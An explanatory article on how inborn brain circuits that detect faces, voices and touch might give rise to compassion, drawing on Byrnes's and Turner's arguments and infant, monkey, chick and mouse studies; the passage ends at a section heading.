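# How inborn circuits that detect faces, voices and touch could produce compassion

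## Why it is hard for an inborn circuit to care about another mind

Compassion is the wish to relieve someone else's suffering. People feel it for relatives and friends, often for strangers, and sometimes for characters in novels. Upbringing and culture clearly shape it, but part of it may be inborn, as hunger and pain are. The difficulty is that genes have to build the inborn parts of a brain before that brain has learned anything about people, and the resulting circuits seem able to respond only to simple signs of other people, such as a face-like pattern, a voice or a stroke on the skin. Neuroscientists don't yet know how a brain gets from detecting these signs to caring about what someone else feels. The problem also interests some AI safety researchers, including Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into that field. He thinks someone may one day build an artificial general intelligence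 (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence) that runs on algorithms similar to the brain's, and he wants such a machine to care about people.

Suppose Ana gets a text message from Ben, an old friend, saying that his scan came back bad and he is frightened. Ana feels awful at once, and soon she is looking up trains to visit him. Nothing on her screen resembles a person in distress. To understand the message, Ana had to learn English, what a scan is for and who Ben is. Someone who reads no English would feel nothing on seeing the same screen. An inborn circuit can't read either, so something else in Ana's brain must have connected the words to Ben's distress.

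### Rewards, drives and a brain in two parts

A common way to think about motives comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical signal called reward. The programmer writes only the reward function, which sets how much reward each outcome earns. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, which develops all its intricate strategy from a reward function that returns +1 for a win and –1 for a loss.

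In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that the brain has a reward function made up of dozens of rules, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He calls these rules innate drives, and holds that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes from them directly or indirectly. Wanting to get out of debt, for example, comes indirectly from innate drives working together with a lot of learned content about money. It is not an innate drive itself, as he points out in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of the same series.

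Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which holds learned content, and a Steering Subsystem, which holds the drives. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It builds a model of the world and makes plans. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that the genome specifies. Byrnes compares these circuits to "business logic", the programmer's term for code that sets out specific rules for specific cases, as tax software does. One rule raises goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing growth and fertility. The Steering Subsystem also sends the reward and other teaching signals that the Learning Subsystem learns from, which is how Byrnes explains why a squirrel's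 cortex becomes good at what squirrels do.

The argument depends most on the claim that the Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch". In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes defines this to mean that these brain parts at first emit signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He compares them to an artificial neural network that starts with random weights. This claim is narrower than the "blank slate" because, on this view, the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not content.

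The evidence for this is decent but indirect. If the cortex does nothing useful at birth, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce everything useful that a newborn does, and Byrnes cites developmental researchers who hold roughly this view. Blumberg and Adolph, for instance, wrote in 2023 that cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Byrnes also warns that infant studies are easy to misread. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

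Chen and Macosko add an argument from anatomy. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of nerve cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum, which hold far more neurons, mostly repeat the same few types. We would expect this pattern if the deep regions hold many special-purpose circuits and the cortex holds many copies of a general learner. But the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and a count of cell types does not show how the cells connect, so two patches of cortex with the same cell types could still have different inborn wiring.

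### Concepts without labels

If the cortex does learn from scratch, nothing marks Ana's concept of Ben as a concept of a person. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes the brain's store of knowledge as a huge set of unlabeled entries along the lines of "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". In his example, Jun tells him that Xiu thinks he is cute. The news is pleasant, so the pattern of activity that encodes it in his cortex has to set off an inborn social reaction. But the circuit that produces the reaction can't look up what a pattern means. It receives the pattern for "Xiu thinks I'm cute" as one more burst of activity, no different in kind from the pattern for "the bus is late".

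Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had used the phrase for the broader question of how the symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. Byrnes uses it for the question of how an inborn circuit can respond to the right learned concept when learned concepts carry no labels that the circuit can read. He has since revised parts of his proposed solution, but the May 2026 version of the paper states the problem in the same way, now with an insult as the example.

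In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the genome can't simply wire the neurons for a concept to the right drive, because different neurons represent that concept in different people. The problem arises even with very simple patterns. Mice run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a hawk, and the circuit for this is in the brainstem, with its own visual input. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark blobs too, but nothing fixes in advance which cells will do it, so the genome can't specify a connection to them.

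The other quick answer, that the brain learns the connection, may be right, but it is incomplete. Training a detector for "my friend is suffering" requires a signal that is on when the friend is suffering and off when he isn't, and whoever proposes the detector has to explain where in the brain that signal comes from.

### Input, belief and world

Ana's distress depends on her belief that Ben is ill and afraid, not on his actual condition or on the sensory input, which is the light from her screen falling on her retina. These three usually go together, but unusual cases separate them. If a thief has Ben's phone and wrote the message as a joke, Ana is distressed even though Ben is fine. If Ben got his bad news but hasn't told anyone, he suffers but she isn't distressed. And if he telephones instead of writing, the sensory input is completely different, but she feels much the same.

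No drive in Ana's brain could follow Ben's condition directly, however natural selection had arranged that brain. Every circuit in it takes its input from nerve cells, which carry signals either from the eyes, ears, skin and inner organs or from elsewhere in the brain. Ben's illness can affect those circuits only through a chain of causes that ends at her senses. If two copies of Ana, identical down to the last synapse, received identical messages, one from a sick Ben and one from the thief, every circuit and every drive would do the same thing in both brains until further news arrived.

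Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so a drive can spread because it tends to help actual children and allies, but the drive itself can only use signals available inside the head. The same is true of drives that have nothing to do with other people. According to an essay on Byrnes's theory in Asterisk magazine, rewards for survival or reproduction themselves would arrive far too late to teach an animal anything, so animals have more immediate rewards, such as those for food, warmth and play.

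None of this makes Ana selfish or deluded, because a motive that her brain computes from beliefs may still be a wish about Ben. But it does make it hard for an inborn circuit to produce that motive. The circuit can easily use sensory input, which arrives along nerve fibres that genes can lay down in advance, but sensory input is the wrong thing to track. Beliefs are much closer to the right thing, but they are made of unlabeled concepts, which an inborn circuit can't easily use.

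### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner (2022) drew a strong conclusion from this difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He starts by supposing that engineers want an AI that values trees, and that they plan to write a rule that inspects the trained system and counts the trees it believes exist. They cannot write this rule before training. The system will probably form some concept of a tree, but nobody can tell in advance which part of the network will hold it or how it will be encoded.

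Turner argues that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires only when someone is thinking about death, so they cannot make people fear death by that route. A person's model of the world is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out random. Even the broad area that handles language varies in location from person to person, and a single concept such as death is even less likely to be in a predictable place. By the same reasoning, he rules out inborn circuits that detect whether a person is thinking about family, about cheating on a partner, or about someone of higher status. The argument does not apply to sensory signals, because they arrive at predictable places. Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces that connects to the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye.

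His claim is only that genes can't directly specify a particular concept. They still help shape the whole adult brain, including its concepts, just as engineers shape a trained network by choosing its algorithm and data.

Turner considers one way around this. If concepts end up in roughly the same relative places in everyone, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along, an inborn circuit could check the usual place for the concept of a person. He objects that people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so the circuit would miss their concept of a person and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. Blind people do care about others, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't what makes people care. This seems a good argument against fixed locations but a weaker one against other ways of finding the concept, and Turner grants that enough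 selection might have produced one. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%.

Those odds seem overconfident. The genome does not need to specify where a concept sits in the cortex if it can pick the concept out by example. An inborn face detector is active mostly when a face is present, so a learning rule could search for whichever cortical patterns tend to be active at the same moments. One reviewer of Turner's essay noted that evolution had built plenty of circuitry for controlling the body before there was a cortex, and that the cortex learns in part to predict the bodily signals this circuitry produces. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is enough to trigger the old fear response. The person replying to the review conceded that the essay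 should have discussed this, but reasonably asked for evidence that the link reaches abstract concepts. Turner's argument seriously weakens the case for a direct wire from "my friend is suffering" to a drive. An indirect route remains possible, but its proponents have to explain how it works.

The genome is also too small to list every adult desire, though it is large enough to supply a handful of basic social concepts. Humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion synapses. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the wider research programme to which Turner's essay belongs, guessed that the inborn reward circuitry would fill thousands of lines of pseudocode, while everything an adult likes and wants would fill millions or billions.

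### The nativist reply

The nativist Peter Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* that humans have an innate system for representing the minds of others, which matures during the first few months of life. By "innate" he means "unlearned". On his account, the system comes with a few primitive concepts, perhaps SEE, INTEND, THINK and TELL, and with simple rules for applying them, such as that an agent who sees something also thinks it. Later learning enriches these concepts. Carruthers's view belongs to a broader tradition in infant research, often called core knowledge, whose members think that babies start life with a few specialised systems for understanding things like objects and agents.

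Much of the evidence comes from studies of false belief. Usually, an infant watches someone see an object put in one place. The object is moved while that person is away, and the experimenters measure whether the infant looks longer, as if surprised, when the person returns and searches in the new place. Dozens of studies on children between six months and three years, using several measures, have seemed to show some grasp of false beliefs. Other experiments concern speech. An agent who has shown a preference for one of two objects can no longer reach either. She looks at a second person and says the made-up word "koba", and the second person hands her the object she didn't prefer. Infants as young as six months look longer at this than when the agent only coughs, as though they expected the second person to learn from the word which object the agent wanted.

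The replication record is mixed. Carruthers himself doubts that the specific results of the study that started this line of work would hold up, and notes that ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers, has reportedly failed to replicate a key looking study of false belief. He blames weak methods for many of the failures and lists a good number of successes. Some researchers who accept the findings think the inborn system tracks things like what another person has in view, but doesn't represent beliefs as beliefs. They think that ability comes from a second system, which children build slowly through general learning.

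Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds of experience, so an infant who shows a grasp of a concept at six months may still have learned it. Carruthers concedes that it is currently extremely hard to tell knowledge that matures from knowledge that is learned. He therefore relies on early appearance together with universality and a plausible evolutionary history, which makes his argument reasonable but not conclusive.

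If Carruthers is right, the problem is smaller, because genes might connect the inborn concept THINK, or a similar concept for feelings, to a drive. Learning would then only have to supply who is thinking or feeling what. Turner's argument would fail for the few inborn concepts, provided that genes can target them. Turner notes that learning from scratch is sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary, since genes might be unable to target inborn concepts too. Byrnes accepts that giving up learning from scratch is a possible answer to the grounding problem, but he doesn't think it is the correct one.

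Even then, much would remain to explain. Ana's knowledge of English, of scans and of Ben is learned on any theory, and it must still be connected to the inborn concept somehow. The primitives on Carruthers's list concern what people perceive, think, intend and say, and none of them stands for being in pain or afraid. A creature can also understand other minds without wishing them well. Carruthers notes that other primates seem to reveal their understanding of minds only in competition, as when a subordinate chimpanzee goes for food only if a barrier hides the food from the dominant one. He suggests that the main difference between humans and other primates in this respect may be motivation.

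### Empathy, sympathy and compassion

Writers use "empathy", "sympathy" and "compassion" loosely, and much confusion about caring comes from mixing them up. Empathy is representing or sharing what another person feels. Ana has empathy if her brain represents Ben's fear, and more of it if she becomes afraid herself. Sympathy is finding another person's good state good or their bad state bad. Ana has sympathy if Ben's fear is bad to her, whether or not she feels any fear. Compassion is wanting to relieve the suffering, and it motivates Ana to help Ben.

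Recognizing another person's feelings, sharing them, feeling sympathy and being able to help do not always occur together. A nurse can want to calm a panicking patient without feeling any panic. Someone who reads about a famine from three centuries ago may feel sympathy for people whom nobody can now help. A person can also recognize how someone else feels and wish that person ill. Byrnes observes that envy is unhappiness at another person's happiness, and schadenfreude is pleasure at another's misery. Both require some representation of how the other person feels, but neither involves sympathy.

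Sharing another person's pain can motivate someone either to help or to withdraw. In Byrnes's account of ordinary, sustained empathy, a person's feelings come to match someone else's, so the other's pain becomes unpleasant for them too and they want it to stop. Helping can end this unpleasantness, but so can shutting the other person out, which Byrnes connects with compassion fatigue, the exhaustion that can lead people to withdraw from those who suffer. Ana could turn off her phone, which would be free and quicker than taking the train, so an account of compassion has to explain why she so often takes the train instead.

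## What inborn detectors pick up from faces, voices and touch

Genes can wire a circuit to the eyes, ears or skin before an animal has learned anything, so an inborn route to compassion probably starts with signals from those organs. Byrnes assumes this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, where he sketches how a small child might come to fear strangers. In his sketch, circuits in the child's brainstem respond to the sight, sound and smell of an adult and trigger fear, unless the child has learned to expect comfort from that adult. He offers it as an exercise and leaves open what exactly those circuits respond to. Researchers have evidence on several such innate detectors (inborn circuits that respond to a simple sensory pattern), and most of it concerns faces.

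### Faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved head-shaped patterns in front of forty newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a drawn face than a blank head or either of two drawings with the same features scrambled. They'd had almost no chance to learn what a face looks like. The delivery staff and experimenters also wore partial masks, according to *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991).

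Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade. Other experiments had found that one-month-olds look equally long at intact and scrambled faces while two-month-olds prefer the intact ones, and it seemed odd for babies to have a preference at birth, lose it and then get it back. So Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment with more care in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*. Each of 24 babies, on average 37 minutes old, lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter slowly moved a face, a scrambled face or a blank along the arc without knowing which one she was holding. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. The preference for the intact face was real but modest, and having any features at all made a much bigger difference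 than having them in the right places.

A further experiment, on 41 newborns, tested how face-like a pattern must be to draw their attention. The babies followed a detailed drawing of a face further than a face with its features in the wrong places or three dark squares arranged as an upside-down face. They followed three squares in the positions of two eyes and a mouth an intermediate distance, which was a little less far than the detailed face, though not significantly (p = 0.064), and not reliably further than the upside-down squares. One-day-olds in a later sample followed the upright squares slightly further than the face, but again the difference wasn't significant. Morton and Johnson concluded that the simplest hypothesis is a detector for three high-contrast blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth. That seems reasonable, but these two samples alone wouldn't establish it.

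Morton and Johnson named the inborn mechanism CONSPEC, after "conspecific", another member of one's own species. They define it as containing information about how the parts of a conspecific are arranged, which the animal has without first seeing any particular example. The information can be crude, because it only has to distinguish a parent's face from the other things a baby commonly sees. Even two circles side by side might be enough. CONLERN is their name for whatever system then learns what particular faces look like. They suggest that in humans it may be an ordinary learning system with no special knowledge of faces, which becomes good at recognizing them because CONSPEC keeps turning the baby's eyes towards them.

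The case for two mechanisms rests on the odd timing of the preference for faces. Babies might lose the preference at one month, or following a moving pattern might just be a more sensitive test than looking at a still one. To find out, the researchers sat older babies in a slowly rotating chair, so that they had to turn their heads to keep a pattern in view. Babies of about five weeks followed the face furthest but showed no preference when looking at still pictures. At ten weeks, babies preferred the face in the looking test but showed no preference in the chair. An early orienting reflex that fades while a learned preference grows explains this reversal well, but a single ability that dips and recovers does not, and neither does a difference in sensitivity. When the researchers split the youngest group by age, the preference in the chair appeared at 23 to 30 days but not at 34 to 43 days,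 although these groups had only 21 and 17 babies.

Later work fits the same general pattern. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* (2017) reviews tests with still pictures and reports that newborns prefer faces, babies between one and three months mostly show no preference, and babies older than three and a half months prefer faces consistently. It also warns that very young babies vary so much in alertness that tests could miss a real preference.

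#### What else sets the detector off

The main rival explanation is that newborns have no information about faces. They see poorly and look at whatever stands out to blurry vision, and a face happens to have large, dark features on a light background. For many patterns without faces, such as stripes and bull's-eyes, this explanation predicts very well where young babies look. Morton, Johnson and another colleague also found some support for it when they designed a checkerboard to suit newborn vision as well as possible. Newborns turned towards the checkerboard far more strongly than towards the standard drawing of a face.

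In 1987 the psychologist Kathleen Kleiner tested whether newborns are drawn to faces only by the contrast they can see. She split images into an amplitude spectrum, which records how much contrast an image has at each level of coarseness, and a phase spectrum, which largely fixes where the edges and shapes are. She then made a hybrid with the amplitudes of a face and the phases of a lattice. If only visible contrast matters, newborns should find the hybrid as attractive as the face. But 48 babies, on average less than two days old, spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Morton and Johnson take this as good evidence that the arrangement matters. Kleiner did not interpret it that way, and her other comparisons favoured the contrast account. For example, babies did not prefer the reverse hybrid, with the phases of a face and the amplitudes of a lattice, to the plain lattice.

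Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, argue that no single visual property explains newborns' preference for face-like patterns. Upright and inverted patterns have the same contrast at every level of detail, yet newborns tell them apart. The preference also depends on whether the features are dark on light, whether they are symmetrical, and the shape of the head, so an account based on general vision would need several filters at once. Reviewers disagree about one popular explanation, a bias towards patterns with more features in the upper half. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) lists a newborn preference for top-heavy shapes that disappears by three months, while Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite brain recordings in which newborns showed no general response to top-heaviness.

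This dispute matters less for the question of compassion than it seems to, because a single face detector and a handful of visual filters that happen to fit faces would both make a baby look at people more than at furniture. A few dark marks on a pale oval would trigger either one. Adults still see faces in clouds and on the Moon. According to *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* (2011), traces of the newborn bias also remain in how readily adults become aware of a face.

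#### Direct gaze

Newborns also seem to prefer faces that look at them. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002) showed 17 babies, two to five days old, pairs of photographs of the same woman, one looking straight ahead and one looking to the side (described in Science News, *The Eyes Have It*). The babies looked longer at the photograph with the direct gaze.

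In other experiments, gaze affected what newborns remembered. In *Cues for Early Social Skills* (2011), Guellai and Streri showed 24 newborns a video of a stranger talking, then photographs of that person and someone new. The babies looked longer at the person from the video, but only if she had looked straight at them. *Premises of social cognition* (2020) reports the same result with 32 newborns, even when the indirect gaze was only slightly off vertically. These samples are small, and the preference for direct gaze may not be universal. In *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* (2021), babies at high risk of autism spent only 47% of their looking time on the direct gaze at birth, but 58% at four months.

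A baby could prefer direct gaze without understanding that someone is looking. Direct gaze puts a dark disc in the middle of a white area, and a detector for contrast patterns could respond to that. Such a detector would respond to pictures as well as people, and the newborns in Farroni's experiment were looking at pictures on a screen.

#### Before birth and without faces

If the preference doesn't depend on experience, it might be present before birth. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, projected dots of light through the wall of the uterus and watched the response on ultrasound. They reported that fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy turned their heads more towards dots arranged like a face than towards the same dots upside down. Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues, in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal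 visual perception*, found three substantial problems in this analysis of 39 fetuses. In their reply, Reid and colleagues say the objections concern the choices made in the analysis, the behaviour of fetuses and the way light passes through the mother's tissue. They stand by their conclusions but agree that the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the study. Until one does, the study adds little to the evidence from babies tested minutes after birth.

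Another way to rule out learning is to raise an animal that never sees a face. Yoichi Sugita did this with infant monkeys in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008). People in masks reared them for six months to two years. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and found human faces as interesting as monkey faces. After a month of seeing faces of only one of the two species, they preferred that species' faces. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (2020) cites this result as evidence for an inborn face template in the vertebrate brain.

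Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) found what looks like the opposite in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*. They also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and scanned their brains. Normal monkeys develop "face patches", areas of visual cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. The deprived monkeys developed patches for other categories, including hands, but none for faces. They also didn't look at faces much.

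The missing patches are consistent with an inborn detector. In Morton and Johnson's theory, CONSPEC is not a face patch, and the cortex cannot build face patches without seeing faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that Arcaro's normally reared monkeys looked at faces before they had face patches, which suggests that something else was directing their eyes.

The behaviour is harder to explain. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that long deprivation may have damaged development in general. Similarly, Maurer reports in *Visual Development* that dense cataracts near birth alter how vision develops in humans, even if doctors treat them within months. But Sugita's monkeys also went at least six months without seeing faces, and they still preferred faces. The two experiments used different pictures and tests on small numbers of animals, so the conflict remains unresolved.

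Chicks avoid some of this difficulty because they can see and walk soon after hatching, so researchers don't have to deprive them of faces for long. Newly hatched chicks approach face-like patterns, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara have recorded neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. These neurons responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to inverted or asymmetric versions. This is probably the most direct evidence that a brain can contain a face detector before the animal has seen a face. However, the neurons were in a higher region of the forebrain, not in the brainstem.

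### Does the brainstem detect faces by itself?

Morton and Johnson guessed that CONSPEC sits below the cortex, probably in or near the superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem that helps turn the eyes and head towards things. This would be a convenient place for an innate face detector because the colliculus receives some nerve fibres straight from the retina and belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. A detector there could send its output to inborn drives without going through the cortex.

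Recordings from monkeys at first seemed to confirm the guess. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (2014), Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus. Of the 216 that responded to pictures, many responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and blurring the pictures made no difference. *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) argues more broadly that a route through the colliculus processes faces in parallel with the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara object that collicular neurons in such recordings responded equally to upright and inverted face-like patterns, which a true face detector should not do.

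Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, used a stricter test. They recorded from 222 neurons while showing two macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched across categories for contrast, size and coarseness of detail. By 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, about half the neurons responded differently to different categories, and nearly all of these responded most strongly to faces. Face areas in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond selectively. A computer program could use the activity of the whole group at 60 milliseconds to tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy. It could tell upright from inverted faces with only 59% accuracy from the early response, where guessing would give 50%.

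The colliculus responds more strongly to faces than to other things, and it does so before the face areas do. When the researchers used a drug to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, almost all visual responses in the colliculus disappeared, along with its preference for faces. The lateral geniculate nucleus has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so the signals must have reached the colliculus through the cortex rather than straight from the eye, most likely by way of the primary visual cortex, the first stage of the visual cortex.

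In the preprint *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) found that silencing the relay cut the average visual response of 115 collicular neurons by 98%, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. The bursts of activity that accompany eye movements were mostly unchanged, so the drug had not made the colliculus unresponsive to everything. Visual responses vanished even in the upper layers, where the fibres from the retina end, and even for movement, flicker and looming shapes, which ought to suit those fibres best. When the researchers silenced the primary visual cortex instead, collicular responses fell in proportion to how much of the picture lay in the affected part of the visual field, and by 95% in the session where all of it did.

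These results also limit what we can infer from mice. Most of the output cells in a mouse's retina connect to the colliculus, so the brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob works on input from the eyes. In primates, only 5% to 10% of these cells connect to the colliculus.

The findings show that the colliculus in adult macaques doesn't detect faces using only direct input from the retina, but they don't show that the detector is learned. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of the primary visual cortex, a bank of filters for edges at different places, angles and sizes, and trained a program to classify pictures from the filters' outputs. The program distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy, much like the colliculus in its early response. So the colliculus could get its face preference from a fairly simple combination of edge signals, without input from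 any brain area that already recognizes faces.

Whether this combination could be inborn depends on how the primary visual cortex is wired at birth. This part of the cortex is a map of the retina, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that monkeys have such a map from birth. If the wiring were random, genes could not specify which signals mean "dark blob, upper left", and the face detector would have the same problem as a detector for the thought of Ben. Genes can direct fibres from one map to the matching places on another much more easily than to one person's concept of a friend. This account requires more inborn order in the cortex than a strict reading of "learning from scratch" might suggest, although Byrnes's version allows the genome to supply large-scale wiring.

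Newborns may use the direct route from the retina and stop relying on it later. Katz and colleagues silenced parts of the brain for only a few hours, in two male monkeys aged 13 to 16. Other researchers have found visual activity in the colliculus of monkeys that lost the primary visual cortex permanently, so the direct fibres may take over in time. An older experiment on anaesthetised monkeys also found surviving responses in a thin upper layer of the colliculus. Katz and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, that the direct fibres mainly help to set up the collicular map during development. None of this shows what happens in a baby. Yu and colleagues say only that their circuit, if it has similar properties at birth, could explain why newborns look at faces.

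Recordings from human newborns don't settle the matter either. Babies one to four days old show a distinct electrical response to face-like patterns, and researchers traced part of it to the cortex. But scalp electrodes locate activity only roughly, and the cortex may be responding to signals that started below it.

### Voices

Newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. They must have learned this preference, since genes can't specify what she will look like.

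DeCasper and Fifer, in *Of Human Bonding* (1980), gave ten newborns less than three days old a dummy that controlled a tape recorder. By changing the length of the pauses between bursts of sucking, a baby could turn on either its mother's voice or another woman's, and most of the babies adjusted their sucking to hear their mother. Fetuses can hear for roughly the last three months of pregnancy, and the mother's voice reaches the uterus well, so this preference is almost certainly learned before birth. Inborn responses to voices are therefore harder to study than inborn responses to faces, because even a baby nine minutes old has been hearing voices for weeks, though it has seen very little.

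Comparing speech with sounds that no fetus has heard gives some idea of what might be inborn. In *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech* (2010), Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues played nonsense speech, rhesus monkey calls and synthetic sounds to thirty newborns. The newborns liked speech and monkey calls equally, and liked both better than the synthetic sounds. Sixteen three-month-olds preferred speech to the monkey calls. A newborn's bias towards voices is thus broad enough to include monkey calls, and it narrows with experience, as the bias towards faces did in Sugita's monkeys.

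Babies respond to crying as well. In *Distress Crying in Neonates* (1982), Martin and Clark played recordings to babies about a day old. Calm babies tended to start crying when they heard another newborn cry, but hardly reacted to their own crying, an older child's or a chimpanzee's. This looks more specific than a dislike of loud noise. But a baby may find the sound of crying unpleasant without connecting it to anyone's distress, so the response isn't evidence of concern.

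Studies of mice show in more detail how a brain comes to act on a cry. A mouse pup that strays from the nest makes ultrasonic calls, and its mother fetches it. Females that have never had pups mostly ignore the calls, but learn to respond after living with a mother and her litter. Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, found that the hormone oxytocin sped up this learning, partly through the left auditory cortex. When they silenced that area, experienced mothers became worse at fetching pups. When they paired calls with oxytocin in females without pups, neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to the calls much as a mother's neurons do.

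Mice learn only part of their response to pup calls. In *Innate and plastic mechanisms for maternal behaviour in auditory cortex* (2020), Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues found that the auditory cortex of inexperienced females already responds to calls with the most typical rhythm. Experience extends the response to faster and slower rhythms. Signals from the calls can also reach the hypothalamus without a learned concept of a pup. In *Neural circuitry for maternal oxytocin release induced by infant cries* (2023), Valtcheva, Issa and colleagues traced a path from a region of the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the hypothalamic neurons that release oxytocin. In mothers, pup calls activated these neurons, but pure tones did not.

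The response to pup calls, like the one proposed for faces, starts as a crude reaction to a typical pattern, which learning then widens or sharpens. The evidence that the response leads to care is better for calls, because the mother mouse carries the pup back to the nest, whereas a newborn that sees a face only looks. But the mother may be acting on a drive to retrieve whatever makes that sound, and experimenters can get mice to approach a loudspeaker that plays pup calls.

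### Touch

Human skin contains nerve fibres, called C-tactile fibres, that seem well suited to detecting strokes. They are thin, carry signals at only about one metre per second, and are common in hairy skin such as that of the forearm. They respond to light touch but provide little information about exactly what is touching the skin or when, much less than faster fibres do.

In *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans* (2009), Löken, Wessberg and colleagues placed fine electrodes in the nerves of volunteers' arms while a machine drew a soft brush across the skin at 0.1 to 30 centimetres per second. C-tactile fibres fired most at 1 to 10 centimetres per second, while faster-conducting fibres fired more as the brush sped up. The volunteers' ratings of pleasantness followed the C-tactile fibres, peaking at the same speeds. Ackerley and colleagues later found, in *Human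 C-tactile afferents are tuned to the temperature of a skin-stroking caress* (2014), that these fibres also respond best when the object stroking the skin is about as warm as skin.

The preferred speed, unlike the preferred voice, is built into the nerve endings, which sort the signal before it reaches the brain. Babies seem to use this signal early. In *Physiological and Behavioral Responses Reveal 9-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Pleasant Touch* (2014), Fairhurst, Löken and Grossmann stroked babies' arms with a brush at three speeds, and the babies' heart rates fell only at the middle speed, 3 centimetres per second. Nine months is long enough to learn that this kind of touch comes with being held, so the experiment doesn't prove that the calming effect is inborn. Adults' average ratings peak at the middle speeds, but many individuals' ratings don't.

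A motorized brush triggers the fibres even though it is obviously not a person. But people's beliefs about who is touching them can also change how the touch feels as it happens. In *Primary somatosensory cortex discriminates affective significance in social touch* (2012), Gazzola, Spezio and colleagues had a woman stroke the legs of heterosexual men in a brain scanner while the men watched a video that made it seem as if either a woman or a man was touching them. The men liked the touch more when they thought it came from a woman, and their brain responses differed, even in an area that handles basic sensations of touch.

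The best evidence linking touch to a drive for company comes from mice. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer a mouse has been isolated, the more it interacts when it gets company again, much as an animal eats more after a longer fast. The researchers found one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active while a mouse is isolated and another that becomes active when the mouse rejoins others. Turning on the isolation neurons made mice seek company.

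They then asked how the hypothalamus detects that a mouse has company. They divided a cage with a perforated screen, so that a mouse could see, hear and smell its companions but couldn't touch them. Afterwards, the mouse behaved as if it had been alone. Isolated mice also preferred walking through a tunnel lined with soft cloth to walking through a bare one. Touch therefore seems to be the signal that satisfies a mouse's need for company, and soft cloth can partly substitute for it.

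This is about as close as anyone has come to finding an innate drive whose social input and place in the Steering Subsystem are both known. But the drive is to be near others, and a mouse that wants contact doesn't necessarily care whether the other mouse is in pain. Nobody yet knows whether people have the same circuit, or whether touch plays as large a part in it. People who talk to a friend by telephone often feel less lonely, which suggests that human company doesn't always require touch.

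### People who have never seen a face

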